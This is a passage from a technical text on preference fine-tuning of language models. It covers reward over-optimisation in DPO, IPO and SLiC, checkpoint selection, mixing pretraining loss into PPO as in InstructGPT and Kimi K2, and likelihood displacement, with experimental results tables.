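In this notation IPO's target is $1/\beta$, twice the $1/(2\tau)$ in the original, so the same coefficient gives different targets in the two papers.

The models were Pythia models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. After SFT on Reddit summaries, each was trained for one epoch on 92,000 pairs of summaries, with seven values of $\beta$ for each loss. GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset, with the two presented in random order.

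For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. Runs with loose KL control (a small $\beta$) reached their highest win rates after only 25% of the epoch, then declined while KL divergence kept rising. The formula Gao and colleagues fitted to PPO also described these win rates well, although a simple quadratic in $d$, the square root of KL divergence, had a similar error.

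A quarter of an epoch here is only about 180 steps at a batch size of 128, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150. The peak rate was $5\times10^{-7}$, so a low learning rate did not prevent over-optimisation. Repetition cannot explain the decline either, because the model had not yet trained on any pair twice.

With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so a single run doesn't show precisely where its win rate peaks. The pattern across 63 combinations of loss, model size and $\beta$ is better evidence. Rafailov and colleagues found similar curves when they trained Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with DPO and SLiC.

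The 1-billion-parameter model was the worst affected, moving much further from its reference than the larger models did at the same settings and beginning to over-optimise almost immediately. In PPO, by contrast, a larger policy over-optimises no less than a smaller one. Size may matter more in DPO because the same network acts as both policy and reward model, and Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models were harder to exploit.

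IPO was less prone to over-optimisation than DPO or SLiC, and showed little or none with the 6.9-billion-parameter model. It also reached lower KL divergences at the same $\beta$. These results support using a fixed target. However, SLiC also stops widening the gap at $1/\beta$, yet it performed much like DPO, so the unlimited gap can't be the whole cause of over-optimisation.

Rafailov and colleagues suggest that all three losses leave too much undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the data contain one vote for A over B, one for B over A, and no comparisons with C. The DPO loss is lowest whenever A and B keep the relative odds they had before training. If those odds were even, a model that splits its answers equally between A and B minimizes the loss, and so does one that almost always answers C, as long as A and B remain equally likely.

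They also trained a small recurrent network to choose paths through a branching tree, using three demonstrations and a single preference. With each loss, the network moved substantial probability onto paths outside the preference data. The amount varied a lot between repeated DPO runs, as one would expect if the loss doesn't determine where the probability goes. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the same objection to IPO, that it can't properly enforce the KL penalty because preference data don't cover everything the reference model might write.

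Answer length is one thing a model can get wrong outside its training data. Rafailov and colleagues measured how well the length of a new response predicted its log-ratio to the reference model. Length explained much more of the variation in this ratio for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones. Adding a length correction to the objective did not remove over-optimisation and may have made it worse, so a developer who controls for length still needs a stopping rule.

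### Loss, accuracy and falling probabilities

A typical DPO training log would not have shown the decline. It includes the loss and the implicit reward accuracy, which is the share of pairs where the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's is higher for the chosen response than for the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation between either measure and win rate for DPO and SLiC. For IPO, accuracy had a weak positive correlation with win rate, but only because larger models both fitted the pairs better and wrote better summaries. Among models of the same size, accuracy did not help predict quality.

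Accuracy is uninformative partly because it counts a pair as correct whether the gap is 0.1 nats or 100. Like validation loss in SFT, both measures also leave out the model's own responses.

The probability of the chosen responses is more informative. Rafailov and colleagues first trained the reference model on responses like the chosen ones, so the average drop in the chosen log-probability roughly estimates KL divergence from the reference model, measured over the reference model's outputs. The model therefore can't change without some drop. When they plotted win rate against the square root of this drop on held-out data, win rate first rose and then fell.

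A developer who stopped at the first decline in chosen log-probability would therefore give up most of the improvement. This measure can still help compare checkpoints, as long as the threshold is based on quality judgments.

### Why three epochs sometimes work better than one

Some well-known DPO models trained for much longer than a quarter of an epoch. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, fine-tuned Mistral 7B on chat data and then applied DPO to UltraFeedback, a set of about 64,000 prompts with responses from several models and ratings by GPT-4. After one epoch of DPO the model ordered its training pairs perfectly, which they took as a sign of strong overfitting. The best chat scores nevertheless came after three epochs:

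| Training | MT-Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT, then one epoch of DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |
| SFT, then three epochs of DPO | 7.34 | 90.6% |

Almost all of the AlpacaEval gain came after the first epoch, which contradicts the idea that perfect training accuracy is a reason to stop. But when Tunstall and colleagues started from a model trained with more than one epoch of SFT, longer DPO training made the model worse.

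The difference from the Reddit experiments isn't that Zephyr trained more gently:

| | Rafailov and colleagues | Tunstall and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Summarising Reddit posts | General chat |
| Base model | Pythia, 1B to 6.9B | Mistral 7B |
| Source of the preferences | People | GPT-4 |
| Judge | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 |
| Peak learning rate | $5\times10^{-7}$ | $5\times10^{-7}$ |
| Steps per epoch | About 720 | About 2,000 |
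| Best result | Within the first quarter of an epoch, with loose KL control | After three epochs |

Three epochs of Zephyr's training took about eight times as many steps as one epoch on the Reddit data. The learning rate fell linearly towards zero, but the weights could still have moved several times as far as in the Reddit run.

The choice of judge probably explains some of the disagreement. GPT-4 supplied both Zephyr's training preferences and its test scores, so a model that learned to exploit GPT-4's biases would do better on both. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 favours both models trained on its output and long answers that may be wrong. People supplied the preferences in the Reddit experiments, so learning the quirks of those labels was less likely to raise the judge's scores.

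The task and the value of $\beta$ may also matter. A model has much more to learn from general chat than from one kind of summary, so it may keep improving for longer. Zephyr used $\beta=0.1$, whereas the earliest peaks on the Reddit data came from the runs with the loosest KL control. No experiment here changes these factors one at a time, so none of them is an established cause.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Camels in a Changing Climate*, used Zephyr's settings to train Tülu 2, a family of models based on Llama 2. People sometimes cite it as further support for three epochs, but the comparison it reports is between three epochs of DPO and none:

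| Model size | AlpacaEval | MMLU | TydiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 73.9 → 85.1 | 50.4 → 50.7 | 46.4 → 44.5 |
| 13B | 78.9 → 89.5 | 55.4 → 55.3 | 53.2 → 39.7 |
| 70B | 86.6 → 95.1 | 67.3 → 67.8 | 53.6 → 35.8 |

Training was stable at every size, and AlpacaEval improved by 8 to 11 points. MMLU scores barely changed. But the two larger models lost 13.5 and 17.8 points on TydiQA, a test of question answering in several languages. These losses are hard to reconcile with Ivison and colleagues' conclusion that DPO improves open-ended answers without degrading other abilities. An earlier checkpoint might have kept more of the multilingual ability, but comparing scores only from before and after training can't show whether it did.

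The chat scores also disagreed. At 7B, AlpacaEval rose by 11 points while MT-Bench fell from 6.30 to 6.27, and the average AlpacaEval answer became 15% longer. AlpacaEval alone would have made the run look better than it was.

*Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024) compares epochs more directly, on the narrow task of avoiding a topic that the model has been told not to mention. A 7-billion-parameter model succeeded 65.6% of the time before DPO and 80.2%, 81.2% and 82.8% after one, two and three epochs. The first epoch produced 85% of the total gain. The paper suggests that a high $\beta$ of 0.5 may have limited the later improvement, and it recommends one epoch because the model must also remain useful for ordinary chat.

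### More pairs and longer runs

A larger preference dataset doesn't automatically justify a longer run, even if it lets training continue without repeating pairs. In the Reddit runs with loose KL control, quality fell before the model had seen any pair twice.

A developer with 300,000 pairs could train on a subset, lower the learning rate, or stop partway through. In experiments on 100,000 prompts, *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) tested DPO learning rates between $5\times10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$, five to ten times lower than Zephyr's.

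Long runs can also fail outright. *GroupDPO* (2026) studies variants of DPO that compare a group of responses to each prompt instead of one pair. One variant, applied with groups of eight to the 7-billion-parameter SFT model of Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, gave these results on mathematics:

| Benchmark | Step 200 | Step 1,139 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 74.2 | 0.0 |
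| AMC23 | 54.5 | 0.0 |
| Olympiad | 43.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva | 28.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME24 | 16.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME25 | 13.3 | 0.0 |

A score of exactly zero on all six tests suggests that the model had stopped producing usable answers, not just that its mathematics had got worse. Adding a likelihood term prevented the collapse, but the final checkpoint was still usually worse than an earlier one. With $\beta=2$, the average score fell from 50.6 at step 500 to 46.5 at the end, while with $\beta=10$ it fell only from 51.2 at step 600 to 50.4. A stronger penalty seems to make the stopping point matter less, at least for this variant.

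Small differences between checkpoints should be interpreted cautiously. In the run with $\beta=15$, the average fell by 1.4 points between steps 1,100 and 1,139. The model is unlikely to have changed that much in 39 steps, so much of the drop is probably noise.

### A checkpoint schedule

Saving a checkpoint only at the end of each epoch would have missed the best models in many of the Reddit runs. Evenly spaced checkpoints within the epoch aren't ideal either, because most of the training under a typical schedule happens early. The table assumes 60,000 pairs in batches of 32, with a learning rate that rises over the first 10% of the epoch and then falls linearly to zero. The last column gives the sum of the learning rates up to each checkpoint as a share of the sum over the whole epoch.

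| Share of the epoch | Step | Share of the summed learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94 | 2.5% |
| 10% | 188 | 10% |
| 15% | 281 | 20% |
| 25% | 469 | 38% |
| 50% | 938 | 72% |
| 100% | 1,875 | 100% |

From the 10% mark on, the summed learning rate at most doubles between checkpoints. If the distance $d$ grows in proportion to that sum and quality peaks within this range, Gao and colleagues' formula implies that the best of these checkpoints keeps at least 94% of the possible gain. Nobody has shown that $d$ grows this way in DPO, so the 94% figure is only a rough guide to checkpoint spacing. If quality is already falling at the 10% mark, the learning rate is probably too high, and lowering it is better than saving checkpoints more often.

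At every checkpoint, the developer should generate responses to the same few hundred held-out prompts and log the KL divergence, the average length and the log-probabilities of held-out pairs. Reading 20 or 30 of the responses will catch a collapse like the one reported in *GroupDPO*.

The main measure is each checkpoint's win rate against the reference model's responses. The judge should not be the model that labelled the training pairs, or the comparison may repeat Zephyr's problem. Using the same prompts at every checkpoint makes the differences between win rates less noisy than the win rates themselves.

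The developer should also test prior abilities at the same checkpoints and score the results item by item. These tests should include abilities that the preference pairs leave out, such as working in other languages, where Tülu 2 declined the most while its chat scores were rising. If computing time is short, the developer can run all the tests at the 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% marks, then test the remaining checkpoints around the best result.

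As with PPO, the safest choice is usually the earliest checkpoint whose win rate is statistically close to the best. Picking the highest of several noisy scores favours checkpoints that scored well by chance, so the chosen model needs a final test on fresh prompts. If the win rate is still rising at the end of the epoch and prior abilities have not declined, a run of two or three epochs is worth trying, with further checkpoints every half epoch.

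A checkpoint from the middle of a run also differs from the final checkpoint of a run planned to end at that step. At the 25% mark in the table, the learning rate is still 83% of its peak, whereas a run planned for 469 steps would have brought it down to zero. If the best checkpoint comes early, it is worth training again with the shorter schedule and comparing the two models. The second run would take a quarter of the original compute in this example, and it may give a better model because the falling learning rate reduces the noise in the final updates.

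## Mixing the original training loss into reinforcement learning

Low learning rates and early stopping limit all changes to the model, wanted or not. Mixing in the pretraining loss is more selective because it penalizes an update only if the update makes pretraining text less probable. But it can preserve behaviors the developer may want to remove, along with useful abilities.

### How PPO-ptx combines two losses

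Ouyang and colleagues developed PPO-ptx after their first PPO models scored below GPT-3 on several public benchmarks. They call such a drop an alignment tax, and they worry that it gives people a reason to use models that are more capable but less aligned. PPO-ptx maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[r_\phi(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

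The training objective adds two terms. One is the reward minus a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta=0.02$, and the other is the average log-probability of passages from GPT-3's pretraining data, multiplied by $\gamma=27.8$.

OpenAI began mixing in pretraining data one stage earlier, during SFT. The policy started from an SFT model trained for two epochs on the demonstrations, compared with 16 for the standalone SFT models, and 10% of its training data was pretraining text. This model was also the reference for the KL penalty, which probably reduces conflict between the penalty and the pretraining term. If SFT had already damaged translation, the KL penalty would hold the policy close to a model that translates badly while the pretraining term pulled it towards one that translates well. OpenAI also tried starting models with no pretraining data and with 50%. Only the 10% setting stood out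 in human ratings, though the PPO results did not seem very sensitive to the choice.

Each round of PPO-ptx then goes as follows:

1. The policy writes responses to 512 prompts, and the reward model scores them.
2. The training program splits the responses into eight minibatches of 64.
3. For each minibatch, it computes the PPO gradient and stores it.
4. It computes the gradient for pretraining passages, eight for every response, multiplies it by 27.8 and adds it to the stored gradient.
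5. Adam updates the weights once, using the sum.

A full run of 256,000 responses therefore uses about 2 million pretraining passages. The coefficient sets how strongly the pretraining loss counts, and the number of passages determines how noisy its gradient is. Doubling the number of passages reduces the noise by a factor of about 1.4.

With four passages per response and the same coefficient, the loss on pretraining text often rose throughout training. In preliminary experiments, 32 passages gave better human ratings but made training a few times slower. OpenAI chose eight, which doubled the training time compared with PPO alone. The 175B PPO-ptx run still used only 1.6% as much computation as GPT-3's pretraining. But for a developer who starts from someone else's pretrained model, the extra training could take up a large part of the whole budget.

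The value 27.8 doesn't carry over to other training code. If one program averages log-probabilities over a passage's tokens and another sums them, the same coefficient makes the term 2,000 times stronger in the second program for a 2,000-token passage. The right coefficient also depends on the scale of the reward. A better way to set it is to try several values and track both the reward and the loss on held-out pretraining text.

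A large coefficient may also act partly like a lower learning rate for the preferences. Adam divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, so if noise from the pretraining passages makes the combined gradient larger, the part of the update that comes from the reward gets smaller. This could help explain why human ratings were less sensitive to the learning rate when OpenAI used the mix, though no experiment there separates this effect from the mix's direct effect.

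### Why the added loss starts out almost neutral

The reward can still influence training when the pretraining loss has a coefficient of 27.8, because an update depends on the gradient of a loss, not its value, and the gradient of the pretraining loss starts near zero on text that the model already fits. Pretraining has adjusted the weights until small changes hardly improve the average loss on that text. The gradients from some passages would still raise a given weight and those from others would lower it, but over many passages they nearly cancel.

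They cancel exactly, on average, if the text consists of the model's own samples. Let $\pi_0$ be the starting model, with weights $\theta_0$. Marek and colleagues show that

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_0}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(x)\big]=\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_0\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big]+\text{constant}$$

The constant is the entropy of the starting model, which training can't change. The KL divergence is lowest when the two models are identical, so its gradient at the starting point is zero. The loss is still positive there, because even a perfect model of the text can't predict the next word with certainty.

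Once the weights have moved by a small amount $\delta=\theta-\theta_0$, the divergence is approximately

$$\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_0\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big]\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}F\,\delta,\qquad F=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_0}\big[\nabla\log\pi_0(x)\,\nabla\log\pi_0(x)^{\top}\big]$$

The Fisher matrix $F$ measures how much each combination of weight changes alters the model's predictions. With coefficient $\gamma$, the gradient of the added loss is $\gamma F\delta$, which is zero at the start and grows in proportion to the distance moved.

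This resembles the penalty on distance from the starting weights, discussed earlier with the learning rate. That penalty is the same for a given change in any weight, whereas the Fisher matrix penalizes weight changes by how much they alter the model's predictions on this text. Changes that leave those predictions the same are not penalized.

Suppose the reward's gradient is a constant $u$. Training settles where it balances the gradient of the original training loss, at $\gamma F\delta=u$. In an independent direction where $F$ has the value $f$, the weights move by $u/(\gamma f)$, so doubling $\gamma$ halves the movement. The weights can still move far where $f$ is close to zero, which is how preference training can keep most of its gains even when $\gamma$ is large.

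### A two-outcome example

Suppose a word has a 0.5 probability of coming next in a pretraining passage. The passage never appears in preference training, but the same weights affect both, so the preference updates happen to raise the word's logit, the raw score $z$ that the model turns into the probability $p=\sigma(z)$. Let the preference gradient on the logit be a constant 0.1.

The gradient of the expected log-probability of the passage's next word is $0.5-p$. Adding it with coefficient $\gamma$ gives a total gradient of

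$$0.1+\gamma\,(0.5-p)$$

which is zero at $p=0.5+0.1/\gamma$. The table shows the total at several probabilities:

| Current probability | Total gradient, $\gamma=1$ | Total gradient, $\gamma=4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | +0.100 | +0.100 |
| 0.525 | +0.075 | 0 |
| 0.550 | +0.050 | −0.100 |
| 0.600 | 0 | −0.300 |

The coefficient makes no difference in the first row because the model still matches the text. After that, the added loss opposes further movement, and the probability settles at 0.6 with a coefficient of 1 and at 0.525 with a coefficient of 4. If the preference gradient then disappears, the probability returns to 0.5 in both cases.

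The Fisher matrix here is a single number, $p(1-p)=0.25$ at the starting point. The quadratic approximation predicts that the logit moves by 0.4 with $\gamma=1$ and by 0.1 with $\gamma=4$, which gives probabilities of 0.599 and 0.525. The approximation is less reliable for large movements. Since $p$ can't exceed 1, the added loss can't produce an opposing gradient larger than $0.5\gamma$. With $\gamma=1$, a constant preference gradient of 0.6 would keep pushing the probability towards 1.

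### Where neutrality breaks down

PPO-ptx starts from an SFT model, not the pretrained model. SFT has already moved the weights, so the average gradient on pretraining text is no longer close to zero, and it starts pulling the model back toward the pretrained one at the first update. This can repair damage from SFT, but it can also undo some of what SFT taught. Mixing pretraining text into SFT should keep this early pull small.

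The cancellation also holds only on average. The gradient from any one batch of passages is not zero, and Adam uses it to update the weights. This noise accumulates over a long run, as in the experiments by Luo and colleagues, which is another reason to use many passages per update.

Text from an unfamiliar source, such as the OLMo data that Marek and colleagues used with Llama, isn't neutral, because the model can reduce its loss by learning it.

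A KL penalty computed on the added text avoids this problem. It compares the trained model's whole next-token distribution with that of the frozen starting model, so its gradient is zero at the start on text from any source. On self-generated text, the next-token loss has the same gradient on average, but the gradient is noisier because the target is a single sampled token instead of the whole distribution.

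Marek and colleagues compared the two losses on a 205-million-parameter model that they pretrained on general web text and then fine-tuned on mathematical text. Forgetting was lowest with the KL penalty, whether the added text was real or self-generated, and only slightly higher with the next-token loss. The experiment used supervised training, so it doesn't show whether the difference matters in PPO. The KL penalty also requires a frozen copy of the model to score the added text. If that copy is the SFT model, the penalty can't restore abilities that SFT already damaged.

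### What the usual KL penalty leaves out

Near the starting point, the usual KL penalty in reinforcement learning has almost the same form as the pretraining term. It adds $\tfrac12\beta\,\delta^{\top}F_{\mathrm{prompts}}\,\delta$, averaged over the training prompts. Unlike the pretraining term, $F_{\mathrm{prompts}}$ measures changes only in the model's responses to those prompts.

An update that damages translation can therefore add little to the KL penalty, but it raises the pretraining loss if the pretraining mix includes French. An update that makes answers to English customer requests more helpful is likely to raise the KL penalty, because it changes the answers, but may barely affect the pretraining loss. Raising the KL coefficient therefore limits the wanted changes without doing much to protect translation.

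The KL penalty also averages over the trained model's outputs, while the supervised loss corresponds to a KL divergence averaged over fixed data, as Lambert explains. The difference becomes large when the model almost stops producing one kind of response. Suppose training reduces a kind of response from 10% of the reference model's output to one in a million. The KL divergence averaged over the trained model's outputs is only about 0.105 nats, because the lost responses so rarely appear in the average. With $\beta=0.02$, the penalty takes just 0.002 off the reward. The divergence averaged over the reference model's outputs is about 1.06 nats, and it keeps growing as the probability falls.

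Ouyang and colleagues compared the two terms in two sweeps on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. They used two reading comprehension tests, SQuADv2 and DROP, on which PPO had scored lower than GPT-3. DROP questions often require some counting or arithmetic.

The first sweep varied the pretraining coefficient. Values of 20 or more reversed the drops in score on both tests. The reward on validation prompts fell as the coefficient rose, but only slightly at the values needed to restore the scores. Human ratings were insensitive to the exact value. The two tests needed different coefficients, but 27.8 seemed to work well for all three model sizes.

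In the second sweep, Ouyang and colleagues removed the mix and raised the KL coefficient as far as 2.0, which is 100 times the default. The reward dropped significantly, and scores on neither test fully recovered. The reference model for this sweep was GPT-3 itself, and using the SFT model instead gave similar results, so the penalty's failure wasn't due to a reference model that had already lost the abilities. They give a more likely explanation, which is that the KL penalty and the pretraining loss act on different text.

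The KL penalty is still needed when pretraining loss is mixed in. "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" varied the penalty's coefficient with the pretraining mix in place, and human ratings were poor at both 0 and 2 and best at around 0.01 to 0.02. Web text rarely resembles an assistant's answer to a customer, so the mix does little to stop the policy from exploiting the reward model's errors on the training prompts. The KL penalty applies directly to the policy's responses to those prompts.

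### What the mix recovered

The table shows results for the 175-billion-parameter models. Few-shot prompts include several worked examples, while zero-shot prompts have none. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most sensible continuation of a passage. The reading scores are F1, which measures the word overlap between an answer and a reference answer, and the translation scores are BLEU.

| Test | Prompt | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
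|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | Few-shot | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| SQuADv2 | Zero-shot | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP | Few-shot | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| DROP | Zero-shot | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English | Few-shot | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| French to English | Zero-shot | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag | Few-shot | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| HellaSwag | Zero-shot | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

SQuADv2 and DROP guided the choice of coefficient, so translation and HellaSwag are a fairer test. With few-shot prompts, the mix recovered about three-quarters of the lost translation performance and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. This is good evidence that the mix protects abilities beyond those used to tune it.

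The zero-shot results are weaker. On DROP, the mix recovered only 2 of the 14 points that PPO had lost. At the smaller sizes, it made almost no difference to zero-shot reading scores:

| SQuADv2 | Prompt | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | Few-shot | 58.9 | 48.1 | 58.3 |
| 1.3B | Zero-shot | 52.0 | 45.4 | 45.5 |
| 6B | Few-shot | 62.3 | 52.3 | 63.8 |
| 6B | Zero-shot | 58.7 | 47.4 | 47.2 |

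One likely reason is the form of the answers. If the reference answer to a question about age groups is "25 to 44", a correct ten-word sentence containing those three words scores only 46% on F1. Few-shot examples show the model that a short answer is expected. Without them, it may fall back on the fuller style that labellers preferred, and training on web text does little to change how the model responds to an instruction.

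The standalone SFT models also suggest that much of that decline may have nothing to do with PPO. At 175 billion parameters, SFT alone scored 15.8 on zero-shot DROP, against 27.5 for GPT-3. However, SFT used no pretraining text in these models, and PPO didn't start from them, so the comparison is indirect.

Mixing in the original training loss made no large difference to labellers' ratings. They preferred the 175B PPO-ptx model to GPT-3 85% of the time. The larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse than the PPO models on prompts that customers had originally written for GPT-3.

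Developers who mix in the original training loss still need to decide when to stop, because the mix counteracts the reward's influence without removing it. Ouyang and colleagues trained three 1.3B models for 512,000 responses, twice the usual number. The models scored above GPT-3 on DROP and SQuADv2 early in training but slightly below it by the end. The researchers also found no benefit from training past 256,000 responses at that size.

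### Pretraining habits that come back

The pretraining loss treats a useful ability and a bad habit alike if both make the text more probable. TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, gives an example. The table shows the share of answers that an automatic judge marked as true with the standard prompt:

| Model size | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 31.2% | 54.6% | 29.7% |
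| 6B | 22.0% | 58.6% | 47.6% |
| 175B | 28.4% | 75.5% | 71.2% |

In the smallest model, mixing in the original training loss erased PPO's entire gain in truthfulness, leaving it slightly less truthful than GPT-3, while the largest model kept nearly all of the gain. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic judge overstated the gains from PPO, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution. But human evaluators also rated the 1.3B PPO-ptx model slightly below GPT-3, while the other models trained with PPO improved.

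The largest model lost more when the prompt told it to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain. With PPO, 58.8% of its answers were both true and informative, compared with 31.5% with PPO-ptx and 24.2% for GPT-3. A developer who cares about truthfulness therefore can't assume that mixing in the original training loss is harmless in a large model.

On CrowS-Pairs, a test of social bias, PPO-ptx returned even closer to GPT-3's behaviour. The test presents two sentences that differ in the group they describe, and the score is the entropy of the model's choice between them. A score of 1 means no preference, while lower scores mean a stronger preference for one sentence in each pair. At 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 scored 0.410, PPO 0.326 and PPO-ptx 0.413. The two smaller PPO-ptx models also scored within 0.004 of GPT-3. By this measure, mixing in the original training loss reversed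 the increase in bias under PPO, but it didn't make the models any less biased than GPT-3.

These sentences are ordinary text without instructions, much like the pretraining data. When OpenAI added an instruction to be respectful, the 175B PPO-ptx model scored 0.243 and the PPO model scored 0.270, so PPO-ptx was further from GPT-3's 0.362. As with the zero-shot reading tests, mixing in the pretraining loss seems to preserve GPT-3's behaviour better on plain documents than under instructions.

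Ouyang and colleagues warn that mixing in pretraining data may make undesirable behaviour more likely if the data contain it. They suggest filtering toxic passages out of the mix or adding synthetic instructions to it, but test neither. Filtering would only stop the mixed-in loss from encouraging the model to imitate such passages. The reward would still have to change what the model had already learned from them in pretraining.

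### Choosing the text

Developers who mix in raw pretraining text don't have to guess which abilities preference training will damage, and the text can also restore abilities that SFT weakened. Apart from the habits it brings back, its main drawback is that the pretraining data for most open-weight models are not public.

SFT examples are already in the right format, but there are usually far fewer of them than pretraining passages. Mixing in InstructGPT's 13,000 demonstrations instead of its 2 million pretraining passages would have repeated each demonstration nearly 160 times, ten times as often as in the 16-epoch SFT runs. When the set is small, using fewer examples per response reduces the risk that the model memorises them. With a million SFT examples, as in Tülu 3, a run of the same length would repeat each one only about twice.

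Mixing in the model's own samples requires no outside data and avoids pulling the model towards an unfamiliar style. A developer could have the SFT model answer a broad set of prompts, including translation and other tasks missing from the preference data, and mix those answers into training. This would aim to protect the model's behaviour under instructions, which web text seemed to preserve poorly in InstructGPT. But the samples also contain the model's mistakes and can't restore an ability that SFT had already removed.

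If the developer uses a KL penalty on these samples instead of the next-token loss, much less text may be enough. Marek and colleagues mostly used replay batches a quarter of the size of the new-task batches, whereas InstructGPT used eight pretraining passages per response. Marek and colleagues used supervised training and mostly tiny models, so their ratio is a starting point for PPO experiments, not a recommendation.

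Selective rehearsal is a way to choose samples automatically. Peng, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing RLHF through Advantage Model and Selective Rehearsal*, describe a PPO model that increasingly lost to its own SFT model on examples of the kind used in SFT. They suspected that PPO was over-training on prompts that the SFT model already handled well. Their method has four steps:

1. The initial policy writes a response to each PPO training prompt.
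2. A sentence-embedding model turns the prompts into vectors, and a clustering algorithm groups similar ones.
3. The developer keeps the highest-scoring responses in each cluster.
4. PPO then runs with a log-likelihood loss on those responses, with a weight of 0.01.

The clusters keep one type of task from filling the whole rehearsal set, which matters because reward models can give some tasks higher scores than others. Peng and colleagues found noticeably different score distributions for programming and question answering, which could lead PPO to spread the style of one task to the other. They also trained the reward model differently, so that it scores each response relative to the expected score for its prompt and keeps those differences within bounds.

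*Stabilizing RLHF through Advantage Model and Selective Rehearsal* describes selective rehearsal as a stronger KL penalty on the most important examples. This is only partly right, because training on only the best responses also shifts the policy toward them. Suppose the initial policy gives a good answer 30% of the time and a poor one 70% of the time. A likelihood loss on unfiltered samples is lowest when the policy keeps those proportions, but a loss on the good answers alone is lowest when the policy always gives good answers. Rehearsal therefore pushes the policy in the same direction as the reward, starting with the first update. If the reward model overrates long answers, the rehearsal set will also contain too many of them.

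Peng and colleagues report that their two changes made training more stable and raised win rates, and that rehearsal maintained performance on SFT-style examples. They used a 176-billion-parameter model, so the method isn't limited to small models, but they ran PPO for only 100 steps. Rehearsal can't protect a skill that never appears in the PPO prompts. Peng and colleagues note that the rehearsal examples could come from other sources, such as mathematics problems, when the model must keep particular skills.

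### The auxiliary loss in Kimi K2

Lambert lists InstructGPT's pretraining gradients among additions that he mostly regards as temporary aids, which developers use to stabilise one system and drop in the next generation. But a similar loss appeared three years after InstructGPT in Kimi K2, Moonshot AI's trillion-parameter model. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an auxiliary "PTX loss" intended to keep the model from forgetting valuable data and from overfitting to the limited set of reinforcement learning tasks.

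Those tasks went beyond preferences to include mathematics, programming and other problems with checkable answers. For creative writing and open-ended questions, the model produced the reward by comparing pairs of its own responses against written criteria. Moonshot added the PTX loss to get consistent improvement across all these areas.

The name comes from InstructGPT, but the training text seems to be different. Moonshot used "hand-selected, high-quality samples" instead of random pretraining passages. It doesn't say whether these came from pretraining data, SFT data or somewhere else. If they are better than what the model would write itself, the loss also teaches the model to imitate them. That appears to be intentional, since the report lists making use of high-quality data as one of the loss's purposes.

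The rest of K2's objective makes such a loss more important. For each prompt, Moonshot sampled several responses from the previous policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, and minimised the average of

$$\Big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)-\tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y\mid x)}\Big)^2$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average reward of the responses to that prompt. The loss makes a response more likely if its reward is above average and less likely if it is below, and a larger $\tau$ makes the change smaller. If a response's reward is 0.2 above average and $\tau=0.1$, its target log-ratio is 2, so its probability should rise about sevenfold.

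This restrains each round of training, but the comparison is always with the previous policy, not the model from which reinforcement learning started. Small changes can therefore add up over many rounds, as they can with reference resets. The PTX loss is the only term in that objective that ties the model to a fixed set of texts.

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* credits the PTX loss with substantially better generalisation across domains, but its description of the method doesn't include the coefficient or results from a run without the loss. Moonshot also added a limit on response length and a gradual reduction in sampling randomness to the same algorithm, so we can't tell from the finished model's performance how much the PTX loss contributed. K2 is evidence that a leading developer found the method worth using at very large scale, but InstructGPT's sweeps are much better evidence of its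 effects.

It is unclear whether Kimi K3, the 2.8-trillion-parameter successor that Kimi (2026) announced, keeps the PTX loss. The announcement leaves training details to a separate technical report. Lambert discusses the missing KL penalty in the recipes from K2 to K3, but he doesn't mention a PTX loss in either. Since K2 did have one, the omission isn't evidence that Moonshot dropped it from K3.

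## Adding a supervised term to DPO

InstructGPT and Kimi K2 combined a supervised loss with reinforcement learning mainly to protect abilities that the training prompts didn't exercise. But in DPO, developers usually add the loss to keep the chosen responses from losing probability along with the rejected ones.

### Likelihood displacement

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while the preference loss improves. It calls displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse. In the Reddit experiments with DPO, win rates at first rose as the chosen responses lost probability, which suggests that displacement is often benign.

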